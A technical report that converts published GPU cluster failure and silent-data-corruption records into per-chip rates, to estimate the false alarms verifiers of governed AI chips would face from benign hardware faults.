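# Hardware failures and silent data corruption in GPU clusters as background noise for tamper detection

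## What a verifier would see from a governed chip, and how faults are counted

Companies train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, usually in clusters of thousands. Only a few firms design and make the most advanced of these chips, which makes them a convenient point of control for governments. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022, with mixed success. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Researchers have therefore proposed ways for an outside party, the *verifier*, to check where a chip is, whether anyone has altered it, and what it has computed. A *governed chip* is an AI chip that a verifier is entitled to check in one of these ways. The *operator* is the party that runs the chip.

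Chips also fail without tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) calls the failure rate of AI chips in large clusters "non-negligible", and records of real training runs support this. A verifier will therefore see *anomalies*, observations that differ from what an untouched, working chip would give, and many of them will come from *benign faults*, hardware faults that nobody caused on purpose. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers a cheater who will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and such a cheater would benefit from tampering that looks like a hardware failure. Any tamper detector therefore has to account for how often chips fail on their own. No operator of a governed fleet has published its failure record, so any estimate has to use figures from ordinary clusters.

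### The checks and the faults that resemble tampering

Many of the proposed checks rely on a signed message. In *attestation*, a chip uses a private key stored inside it to sign a report on its identity and the software it runs, and the verifier checks the signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) outlines a more ambitious version, in which chips would sign certificates of which code and data produced a given model, and the operator could not simply leave a certificate out. Signed messages can also help check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Because signals have a maximum speed, the round-trip time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, and repeating the test with several servers narrows down the region.

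All of this assumes that the chip answers. A dead network link or a crashed host computer would stop it from answering, and so might a fault in the chip's own control circuitry. Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs lack a dedicated security module and instead have a more general-purpose GPU System Processor (GSP), which takes over driver tasks from the host. If requests for a signature pass through the GSP, or through driver software that depends on it, a GSP crash would end contact just as unplugging the chip would. Slow replies are ambiguous too, because congestion and indirect routing lengthen the delay. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst about a chip whose replies no longer rule out a forbidden location. Under that policy, a degraded link would make a chip suspect even if it kept answering.

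Inventory checks track chips as physical objects. Shavit proposes a directory that ties each chip's unique ID to an owner, and inspectors who pick chips at random and check that the serial number on each chip matches the one they requested. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 2,980 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of PaLM, a large Google language model, within 30 days of its end. Only 60 inspections a year would be needed for a run about fifty times larger. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) proposes adapting such inspections from nuclear accounting, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends pairing a central chip registry with timing-based location checks.

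When an operator replaces a failed chip, one serial number disappears and another takes its place. The same would happen if someone sold the chip and put a different one in its slot. Shavit requires owners to keep the directory current when chips are damaged, and expects an investigation if one owner loses a large number of them. For routine replacements, much depends on how soon the owner records the change and whether they can still produce the dead chip. The problem is harder for designs that lock a fixed set of chips into a pod and let them communicate only with one another. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether such a pod can be securely updated to replace broken hardware.

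*Tamper-evident* enclosures let an inspector notice an attack quickly but do not prevent it. *Tamper-respondent* enclosures have sensors that track their electrical properties, such as capacitance, and an abnormal reading makes the chip deactivate itself or wipe its memory. A drifting sensor could trigger that response with nobody near the machine, and a technician who opens a server to fix a fan would leave a broken seal. A false trigger would also show up a second time, as lost contact, because a chip looks dead from outside once it has erased the key it needs to start. Existing failure records give some indication of how often technicians have to reach the hardware, but they will help little with sensor faults, because engineers have yet to test these techniques extensively on high-performance AI chips.

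The remaining check is to redo some of the work. In the scheme that Shavit builds on, the operator saves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at intervals. The verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the training steps up to the next, and accepts the result if the recomputed weights differ from the saved ones by less than a small tolerance. The tolerance is needed because hardware-level noise makes even honest repetitions differ. A stricter variant, *deterministic replay*, fixes the order of every operation so that healthy hardware must give identical bits.

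The fault that matters here is *silent data corruption* (SDC), a wrong result that hardware produces without any error signal. Under deterministic replay, a single corrupted bit that reaches the output causes a mismatch. Under a tolerance, small corruptions pass and large ones fail, but a generous tolerance presumably also leaves more room for a forged record. A mismatch may also come from an error in the verifier's own rerun rather than in the original run. The rerun starts from a saved copy of the weights, which already contains any earlier corruption, so only errors after that point cause a mismatch.

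Baker and colleagues add an accounting test, in which the verifier checks whether declared work explains all the chip-hours and power a site used. Crashes also complicate this test, because hours spent repeating work after a failure could look like undeclared work unless the operator declares the repeats.

The table pairs each check with benign causes. The pairing is an inference from the designs, not an observation from a fleet under verification.

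| Check | Anomaly | Benign fault that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed report or timed reply | No answer, or a late one | Crashed GSP or host; dead or degraded network link |
| Serial-number inventory and inspection | Expected chip missing, unknown chip present | Replacement of a failed chip before the directory catches up |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-respondent enclosure | Broken seal, sensor alarm, erased key | Sensor fault; repair of another part |
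| Recomputation of declared work | Results do not match | SDC in the original run or in the rerun |

### False-alarm rates and deployment so far

Nobody appears to have published a measured false-alarm rate for any of these checks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that alerts which are rare for any one chip could still disrupt a cluster of thousands, and they leave the reduction of false positives in location checks as a research question. Shavit's formal definition of a sound recomputation protocol requires the verifier to accept a true training record with probability above 1 − δ₁, "for some small δ₁". This makes δ₁ an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, but the definition gives it no value. In the most elaborate modeling so far, researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspection with timing-based location checks.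 The results that Tavenner reports cover cost and the number of diverted chips each method would find, but not the number of chips it would wrongly flag.

As of November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks chips' identity and location, covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software began as an option that customers install themselves. Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*, published before the release, described it as using attestation and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The software falls far short of treaty verification. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional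 appearance* relays a TechCrunch report that the tool cannot by itself identify smuggled inventory, and the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification under US law, was still a proposal at the end of October.

Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes a single agent on the customer's machines that reports both hardware health and location. The health data could explain many anomalies that might otherwise cause false alarms. But if the host crashes, the agent presumably stops too, and the verifier loses both the location report and the health readings that might have explained why it was missing.

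### Kinds of fault

Engineers classify hardware faults partly by what an operator notices. In a *hard failure*, the device stops working or drops out of the system, and the work that depends on it visibly halts. A *detected error* is a wrong value or state that the hardware or software catches and reports. The usual example is memory with *error-correcting code* (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory can repair some bit errors and flag others that it cannot repair. Silent data corruption (SDC) is an error that nothing catches.

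Faults also differ in how long their cause lasts. A *transient fault* leaves no damage. For example, a stray particle flips a bit, and the same computation comes out right the next time. A *permanent fault* is a lasting defect in the device, though it may corrupt results only for certain data or at certain temperatures. An *SDC-defective GPU*, one with a permanent fault that makes it corrupt results repeatedly, may therefore compute correctly nearly all the time. A verifier has some hope of reproducing an error on the suspect chip if the fault is permanent, but a transient fault leaves nothing to find.

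### Four counts that are easy to confuse

Published failure records count interruptions, error messages, faulty devices or replaced devices, and these figures are not interchangeable. For example, the memory of one GPU might begin to fail, filling the system log with 300 error messages over a week. (On Nvidia hardware, many such messages are *XID errors*, numbered codes that the driver writes to the log.) If two training jobs crash and a technician then replaces the GPU, that single defect produces 300 error messages, two interruptions, one faulty device and one replacement.

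An event can also appear in one count but not in others. A failed network switch can interrupt a job even though every GPU is working properly. ECC can correct and log an error without interrupting the job. Technicians sometimes remove a GPU they suspect is faulty and find nothing wrong with it. A GPU with an SDC defect may stay in service for months because it hasn't triggered an error message or a crash. Interruptions are also counted per job, not per chip. When thousands of GPUs train one model in step, the failure of one will usually stop them all.

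None of the four exactly matches what a verifier would record. Replacements come closest, since each one changes a serial number. Interruptions are a less accurate measure of lost contact, because a healthy chip can still answer a challenge after its job crashes. For failed recomputations, the useful figures are the number of SDC-defective GPUs and how often each corrupts a result. Ordinary failure logs miss most of this corruption because it is silent.

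### Rates and expected variation

Clusters differ in size and observation period, so comparing their fault counts requires a common unit. A *GPU-year* is one GPU in service for one year, or 8,766 hours. A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 governed chips accumulates 10,000 GPU-years in one year. If benign faults cause 0.01 losses of contact per GPU-year, the fleet will average 100 such losses in that year.

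Many studies report the *mean time between errors* (MTBE), the inverse of an error rate, which is operating time divided by the number of logged errors. For losses of contact in the invented fleet, the same calculation gives 876,600 GPU-hours per event, or a hundred years. This figure measures how rare the events are across the fleet; no GPU will last that long. Because the fleet has 10,000 GPUs, a loss of contact occurs somewhere in it about every 88 hours of clock time on average (876,600 divided by 10,000), so confusing the two intervals produces an error of a factor of ten thousand.

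Permanent faults can be counted by *incidence*, the number of new faults per GPU-year, or by *prevalence*, the share of devices that are faulty at a given moment. Suppose ten chips in the fleet become SDC-defective each year, an incidence of 0.001 per GPU-year. If the operator finds and removes each after six months on average, about five are in service at any time, a prevalence of 0.05%. If detection takes two years, about twenty are in service, a prevalence of 0.2%. For rare faults in a steady state, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the time a fault goes unnoticed. A one-time screening of a fleet measures prevalence, so estimating a yearly rate from it requires an assumption about that time.

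The number of losses of contact varies from year to year around the average of 100. If faults occur independently and at a constant rate, the yearly count follows a *Poisson distribution*. With mean μ, the probability of exactly k events is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!, and the standard deviation is the square root of μ. Here that is 10, so in about 95% of years the count falls between roughly 80 and 120. The relative spread is larger in a smaller fleet. With 100 such chips, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, and more than a third of years pass with no event. These figures assume that the rate of 0.01 per chip per year is correct, and an error in it would shift the whole range.

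The assumption that faults are independent is the weak one, because a single power fault or dead switch can take many chips offline together. This causes *overdispersion*, which means the count varies more than it would if faults were independent. Suppose the 100 losses arrive in groups of eight, a whole server at a time. The mean stays at 100, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 28. A verifier who assumed independence and opened an inquiry whenever the yearly count passed 130 would expect a false alarm in fewer than one year in 500, but would actually get one about every eight years.

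## Interruption counts from single training runs

Engineers have to find out why a large training job stopped unexpectedly before they can trust a restart, so large runs leave fairly complete records of the faults serious enough to stop work. The best-known record, in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers 54 days of training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for firmware upgrades and changes of configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

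### Converting the Llama 3 record to rates

Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days amounts to 884,736 GPU-days, or about 2,422 GPU-years at 365.25 days per year. The 419 unexpected interruptions therefore come to 0.173 per GPU-year, or about 17 for every 100 GPUs running for a year. This assumes that every GPU was in the job for all 54 days. If some were not, the true rate is a little higher.

The table gives 95% Poisson intervals because the rarer causes have so few events that chance alone could have changed their rates substantially. For the six SDC interruptions, the lower limit is an average of 2.2 events, at which six or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is an average of 13.1, at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 2,422 GPU-years gives a range of 0.09% to 0.54% per GPU-year.

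| Cause recorded by Meta | Count | Share of 419 | Rate per GPU-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% | 6.1% | 5.2–7.2% |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 72 | 17.2% | 3.0% | 2.3–3.7% |
| SRAM (memory on the processor die) | 19 | 4.5% | 0.78% | 0.47–1.2% |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | 17 | 4.1% | 0.70% | 0.41–1.1% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% | 0.25% | 0.09–0.54% |
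| Thermal interface or sensor | 6 | 1.4% | 0.25% | 0.09–0.54% |
| *All GPU causes* | *268* | *64.0%* | *11.1%* | *9.8–12.5%* |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% | 2.2% | 1.7–2.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.0–2.0% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% | 1.3% | 0.9–1.9% |
| Nine smaller causes | 30 | 7.2% | 1.2% | 0.8–1.8% |
| **All unexpected interruptions** | **419** | **100%** | **17.3%** | **15.7–19.0%** |

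The shares here are calculated from the counts because Meta's published percentages contain an error. Meta lists faulty GPUs at 30.1%, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The published shares add up to 94.9%, and correcting that one entry brings them to 100%, apart from rounding. The error also affects the paper's text, which attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPU problems when the counts give 64%.

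The largest row is the vaguest for a verifier, because Meta does not say how many of the 148 "faulty" GPUs were dead and how many could still have signed a message. The GSP row is smaller but easier to interpret, since a GSP crash could end contact with a governed chip. In this run, GSP failures stopped the job 0.7 times per 100 GPU-years.

### Counts from other runs

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta later published a similar table for a larger, recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). It lists 678 unexpected interruptions. The paper does not give the period the table covers, but it reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is 10.5% per GPU-year, well below the Llama 3 figure.

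Most of the improvement came from the GPUs' processors. Faulty GPU compute caused 50 interruptions, about 0.8% per GPU-year, against 6.1% for faulty GPUs in the Llama 3 run (the two labels may not cover the same faults). Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for specific failure modes and "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". HBM became the leading cause, with 155 interruptions, even though its rate fell from 3.0% to about 2.4% per GPU-year, because other causes shrank faster. Faults in devices attached over PCIe, the link between a host computer and its GPUs and drives, rose from negligible to 122 interruptions, partly because of a firmware bug in the drives. The newer table has no separate row for the GSP, so it is unclear whether that problem went away or moved under another label.

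Numerical errors and silent data corruption account for 37 interruptions, about 0.57% per GPU-year. That is more than twice the Llama 3 rate, though this category is broader and includes any run that produced invalid numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

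The average bad server therefore stopped the job about five times, so a Poisson interval around the 37 interruptions would be far too narrow, and the seven bad servers are the better count. At a rate of 10.5% per GPU-year, 678 interruptions imply about 6,460 GPU-years of operation. If each bad server contained one bad GPU, the engineers found about 0.11 bad GPUs per 100 GPU-years, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.22. The same caution applies to Llama 3's six SDC interruptions, because Meta does not say how many GPUs caused them.

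Data on newer chips come from a much smaller cluster. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in late 2025. Over 55 days, Lablup, which supplied the cluster's management software, identified ten GPU failures from XID errors and three more GPU hardware failures that produced no XID error. Thirteen failures in 75.9 GPU-years is a rate of 17% a year, with an interval of 9% to 29%. The interval includes the 11% rate for GPU causes in the Llama 3 run, so the data do not show that B200s fail more often than H100s. The ten XID failures were clustered on seven servers, one of which failed three times.

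Lablup lists the error codes for each of the ten, which allows a guess at what a verifier would have seen. Three were codes for a GPU that had "fallen off the bus", meaning that its host could no longer reach it, and one was a GSP timeout. Those four would probably have ended contact until someone rebooted the server or reset the GPU. Another four were errors on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server, and needed a GPU reset, so contact would have dropped at least briefly. The remaining two were contained memory errors that needed only a software restart, and the chip could presumably have kept answering. Counting only the first four as losses of contact, the rate over 75.9 GPU-years would be 5% per GPU-year, but the interval of 1% to 14% makes this little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

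Operators also replaced a GPU that had never logged an XID error. It had swapped 254 defective memory rows for spares by the time the host stopped recognizing it. A verifier would have seen the chip go silent and a different serial number appear in its place, with no XID error to explain the change. Lablup also reports an administrative failure that could easily happen with a chip registry. After one hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licenses, and the affected servers could not rejoin the cluster for hours.

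Figures for older and smaller runs are rougher. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware issues "almost every week" on 480 A100 GPUs. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), cites two earlier cases. Training for BLOOM had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, and training for Meta's OPT-175B had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 A100s. The table lists these figures alongside the larger records.

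| Run and source | Chips | Events counted | Rate per GPU-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100 | 419 unexpected interruptions | 17% |
| Meta's later job, Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 678 unexpected interruptions | 10.5% |
| Solar Open, Lablup | 504 B200 | 13 GPU hardware failures | 17% |
| Solar Open, Lablup | 480 in the job | 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours | 32% |
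| K2, *LLM360 K2* | 480 A100 | About one hardware issue a week | about 11% |
| BLOOM, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 14–27% |
| OPT-175B, same survey | 992 A100 | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | over 100% |

Much of the spread arises because the teams counted different kinds of interruptions. The 23 terminations in the Solar Open run include deliberate stops by operators, and the OPT figure combines hardware failures with infrastructure and other outside causes. Excluding OPT, the rates fall between roughly 10% and 30%, even though the runs used three generations of GPU and clusters that differed in size by a factor of more than 80.

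Several other published records cannot be converted to a rate. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) lists 184 hardware failures during training on up to 8,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but not the length of the run. The most common named causes were optical modules in the network (36) and HBM (33), while the processors accounted for only eight. The report also gives an average of four days between failures, but at that pace 184 failures would take two years. That average refers to "core cluster hardware" and presumably excludes many of the listed failures. *Ensuring Reliable Model Training on NVIDIA DGX Cloud* charts the types of failure in a run on about 6,000 GPUs, but the accompanying text gives neither counts nor the length of the run. It also reports less than 1% downtime from hardware failures in runs of up to 10,000 GPUs. Downtime depends on how fast a job recovers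 as well as how often it fails, so a job that fails once a day and loses ten minutes each time is down for only 0.7% of the day. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one SDC event every week or two in training its Gemini models, but that figure is also per run, not per chip.

### Time between failures as clusters grow

*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research organization Epoch AI, uses the Llama 3 record to project how often hardware would fail in larger clusters, assuming a constant failure rate per GPU. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have a failure about every 3 hours, a cluster of 100,000 every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million every 3 minutes.

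The figure of 50,000 GPU-hours per failure counts all 419 unexpected interruptions, including 54 software bugs, which do not necessarily become more frequent as a cluster grows. Counting only the 268 GPU interruptions gives about 79,000 GPU-hours per failure, or 48 minutes between failures on 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI notes that manufacturers rarely disclose failure data and that new hardware fails more often during a break-in period. It chose the Llama 3 cluster partly because the GPUs there were past that period.

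Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs is worse than either calculation. Salpekar and colleagues report one failure every 18 minutes, whereas the rate on their 32,000-GPU job would imply one about every 50 minutes at that size. Tripling the number of GPUs therefore multiplied the failure rate by more than eight. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they do not break it down by cause. Newer hardware might explain part of the gap, as might the network, which has to span several buildings for 100,000 GPUs.

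Dividing by cluster size also does not reconcile figures from different clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job, or about 8,100 GPU-hours per failure. The 32,000-GPU job averaged about 83,000. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection of 0.23 hours between failures for 131,072 GPUs, or about 30,000 GPU-hours per failure. These rates differ by up to a factor of ten with no steady trend by size, so the hardware, its age and the rules for counting a failure probably matter more. A verifier who used a rate from another cluster could be wrong by a similar factor.

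The intervals between failures can be shorter in a larger job even if its chips are just as reliable. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, 100,000 governed chips would have the same number of faults a year in one large job as in a hundred small ones, but every fault would stop the large job.

### What interruption counts leave out

After an interruption, the same chip often returns to use. Kim and colleagues distinguish failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. They cite two estimates of the share that can resume, 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If those shares held for Llama 3, between 5% and 13% of its GPUs a year would have needed some intervention. Even fewer would have been replaced, since a reset or reboot leaves the serial number unchanged.

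Repairs can also remove working GPUs from where an inspector expects to find them. When hardware failed, the K2 team immediately removed the whole eight-GPU server and replaced it with one of four spares. Epoch AI estimates that a million-GPU cluster would lose 20 servers an hour, so if each took a day to replace, about 480 would be out of service at any moment. Those servers would hold 3,840 GPUs, most of them presumably working, and an inspector might not find them where the inventory lists them. The estimate treats every failure as a lost server, which seems too pessimistic given the figures from Kim and colleagues.

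Simultaneous failures, however, lower the count, because two GPUs that fail together interrupt the job only once. Lablup found 21 failures on individual servers within 14 cluster downtimes, an average of 1.5 per downtime.

Interruption counts omit faults that never stop the job. Meta reports that some GPUs kept working but ran slowly enough to hold back thousands of others, and Lablup's operators repeatedly kept suspect servers out of the main job because training had slowed. Hot afternoons alone changed the Llama 3 run's speed by 1–2%. These slowdowns would matter to a verifier who compares declared work with chip-hours.

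Training records also provide little evidence about chips that are idle or running finished models for users. Heavy training loads can bring out defects that factory tests miss, as *LLM-PRISM* notes, so fault rates measured in training may be too high for lightly used chips. But operators watch flagship training runs closely and remove weak GPUs. Those GPUs may then be used for other work, where a verifier would still have to account for them.

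Newer training software will make interruptions a poorer guide to chip failures. Salpekar and colleagues built a system that splits a job into 10 to 20 replicas. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts while the others continue. They developed it because a conventional restart takes up to 10 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. With such a system, whole-job stops would become less frequent even if chips failed as often as before.

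## Error logs from whole clusters over months and years

Logs from whole clusters cover small jobs, idle GPUs and servers that keep breaking, as well as large training runs. They also span enough time to show how failure rates change. But their error counts are harder to interpret, because a log entry may repeat an earlier one or result from a user's programming mistake.

### Failure rates in Meta's research clusters

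*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, RSC-1 with about 16,000 A100 GPUs and RSC-2 with about 8,000. The clusters ran 4 million jobs over more than 150 million GPU-hours, or about 17,000 GPU-years. Software checked each server every five minutes for faults such as an unreachable GPU or a broken network link. The researchers counted a hardware failure when a server stopped responding during a job, or when a job crashed and a serious check failed in the job's last ten minutes or in the five minutes after it ended.

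For jobs on more than 128 GPUs, Kokolis and colleagues found 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on RSC-1 and 2.34 on RSC-2. With eight GPUs per server, that is 30% and 11% per GPU-year, about the same range as in the single training runs. The two clusters share a design, and they suggest that heavier workloads on RSC-1 may explain the difference. Technicians also swapped GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1 as on RSC-2.

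At RSC-1's rate, a 1,024-GPU job would fail about every 29 hours. Kokolis and colleagues give 7.9 hours for jobs of that size, and *TrainMover* cites that figure. But their model predicts about 7 hours for 4,096 GPUs, so the 7.9 hours may belong to a larger job size. Without that figure, Meta's published rates differ by a factor of about three rather than ten. They range from one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours on RSC-1 to one per 82,000 on RSC-2 and one per 83,000 on the later 32,000-GPU job.

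These rates count failures, not the number of chips that stop responding. When a server stops responding, all eight of its GPUs become unreachable. RSC-1's rate works out to 2.4 failures per server per year, so if every failure cut off the whole server, the average chip would become unreachable 2.4 times a year rather than 0.3 times. That is an upper limit for these failures, because many of them would leave the chips able to respond.

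Unresponsive servers were the largest category, causing 14 failures per 100 GPU-years on RSC-1 and 37 on RSC-2 across jobs of all sizes. Kokolis and colleagues attribute some of these to small experimental jobs that caused groups of related failures. Some unresponsive servers had failed no health check beforehand, probably because the checks could no longer run. In those cases the operator would have no recorded cause to show a verifier.

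### Symptoms with more than one cause

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger but less detailed count, classifying three months of incidents across 778,135 training jobs. Failures are explicit if an error message or exit code points to their source, and implicit if a job hangs, slows down or produces invalid numbers without a clear signal. The paper's table lists 39,687 explicit failures, 6,096 implicit ones and 9,582 restarts that engineers made on purpose. Its text gives lower totals of 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures, and the gap between the implicit totals equals the 148 incidents of invalid numbers. The paper does not give the size of the fleet, so these counts cannot be converted to a rate per GPU.

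Even explicit failures often have unclear causes. The most common, with 19,968 incidents, was a "CUDA error", a general failure in Nvidia's programming software that can come from a bad chip or a bug. Only 188 incidents were clearly GPU memory errors, and 76 involved GPUs that had become unavailable. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of one month of ambiguous incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Infrastructure faults caused 21 of 26 hung jobs but only 21 of 62 illegal memory accesses, and user code caused the rest.

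A verifier who asks why a chip misbehaved may have to wait for an answer. ByteDance's engineers usually located the source of an explicit failure in 2 to 15 minutes, but one hung job took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. When the company's software cannot quickly find the faulty machine, it removes the whole group of suspect machines so that the job can restart sooner. This also removes healthy chips, and the operator may not know at first which chip is faulty.

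### From log lines to errors on Delta

Delta is a University of Illinois computer system that researchers across the United States use for science and machine learning. Two papers examine its GPU errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, covers 848 A40 and A100 GPUs over 855 days from January 2022, including a testing phase. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), the version presented at the SC25 supercomputing conference, leaves out the A40s and the testing phase but adds H100s. It covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours.

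GPUs often log the same message many times in a row. Both papers count identical messages from one GPU as a single error if each comes within five seconds of the previous one. For example, messages at 0, 3, 7 and 20 seconds count as two errors, because only the final gap is longer than five seconds. The researchers report that longer windows barely changed the totals.

Merging removes the duplicates within a burst, but a broken GPU can produce many bursts. The preprint counts 38,905 uncontained memory errors (errors the GPU failed to confine to the affected program), and one GPU produced 99% of them. One such error went unresolved for 17 days and filled the log with more than a million lines. The SC25 paper, which leaves out the testing phase, counts only 11 uncontained errors on the A100s.

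The count of GSP errors has a similar problem. The SC25 paper reports 3,857 on the A100s, but only 31 jobs encountered one. Delta's A100s were busy about half the time, so thousands of separate faults would have hit far more jobs. Most of the 3,857 errors were probably repeats on GPUs that had already stopped working. There were roughly 60 separate faults (5 to 6 per 100 GPU-years) if half of them struck idle GPUs, or 31 (about 3 per 100 GPU-years) if they occurred only under load.

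The table shows both sets of logs as events per 100 GPU-years. The RSC columns count failed jobs, while the Delta columns count merged errors from the SC25 paper, so Delta's A100 figures for GSP and NVLink errors greatly overstate the number of faults.

| Fault | RSC-1, A100 | RSC-2, A100 | Delta, A100 | Delta, H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP error | 4.2 | 0.7 | 351 | 1.2 |
| GPU unreachable from its host | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
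| NVLink error | 0.2 | 0.4 | 175 | 0 |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Failed row remapping | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| InfiniBand network link | 6.0 | 6.0 | not counted | not counted |

Delta's H100 record covers only 243 GPU-years, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5.

### Faults that end contact

A GSP error means that the GPU's control processor failed to respond to a request from the driver. In the SC25 paper, Cui and colleagues found that over 99% of GSP errors on A100s either recurred or left the GPU in an error state. Clearing that state required someone to reset the GPU or reboot the server. From outside, a GPU in that state would look much like one whose operator had blocked its replies.

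A GSP fault would block attestation only if signing depends on the GSP, and neither Delta paper tested that. Cui and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud service recommends disabling the GSP for stability. Operators could not do this if the verification scheme relied on the GSP.

Software changes can quickly change the rate of GSP errors. On Meta's clusters, an error in newly released code caused the GSP timeouts, and a driver patch fixed them. Delta's H100s had only three GSP errors, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to better drivers. A driver update could make a verifier's expected rate out of date, and a bad update could make chips across the fleet stop responding in the same week.

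GPUs fell off the bus less often, with ten such errors on Delta's A100s and none on its H100s. Meta's logs show 0.5 to 1.9 job failures per 100 GPU-years from PCIe faults. In about half of those cases, the logs also showed that the GPU had fallen off the bus.

Delta's operators recorded another 27 A100 servers and nine H100 servers that locked up before the driver could log an error, or about 10 lockups per 100 server-years for the A100s and 15 for the H100s. A lockup affects every GPU in the server, so each chip would stop responding at the same yearly rate, 10% to 15%. On Delta, unexplained lockups may therefore have made more chips unreachable than falling off the bus did.

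Assuming that every serious error took down a server, the SC25 paper estimates that Delta's servers were available 99.3% to 99.4% of the time, which would leave 60 to 70 of every 10,000 chips offline at any moment. But the 5,700 server-hours it reports as lost to GPU downtime are only 0.2% of the total, or about 20 chips in 10,000. The average outage lasted 0.9 hours for A100 servers and 2.2 hours for H100 servers, so 5,700 hours imply at least 2,600 outages, or about eight per server per year. Some were much longer, including one after a GSP error, when operators took 23 hours to let the server's other jobs finish and reboot it. The number of silences a verifier would record therefore depends heavily on how long a chip must be silent before it counts.

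### Memory faults

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies packaged beside the GPU's processor. The error-correcting code on these GPUs can repair one wrong bit in a block of data and detect two, but it can miss larger errors. When the code detects an error it cannot repair, the GPU tries to end only the affected program and stop using that part of memory. At the next reset, it replaces the defective row of memory cells with a spare, a process called row remapping, which fails if no suitable spare is left.

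The SC25 paper reports 24 uncorrectable errors on Delta's H100s. Remapping succeeded after 16 of them and failed after the other eight. The H100s in these systems have 2.4 times as much memory as the A100s but the same limit of 512 remapped rows. Even a successful repair interrupts contact with the GPU, because remapping needs a reset. After one uncorrectable error on an H100, the server was unavailable for 19 hours.

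The SC25 paper's abstract reports that H100s have a "3.2x lower per-GPU MTBE for memory errors" than A100s. The mean time between uncorrectable memory errors (MTBE) on one GPU was 88,768 hours for H100s and 283,271 hours for A100s, which is equivalent to 9.9 and 3.1 errors per 100 GPU-years. Most of that difference comes from the H100s having more memory. Per gigabyte, their time between errors was only about 25% shorter, and chance alone could produce that remaining gap because there were only 24 errors for one model and 34 for the other.

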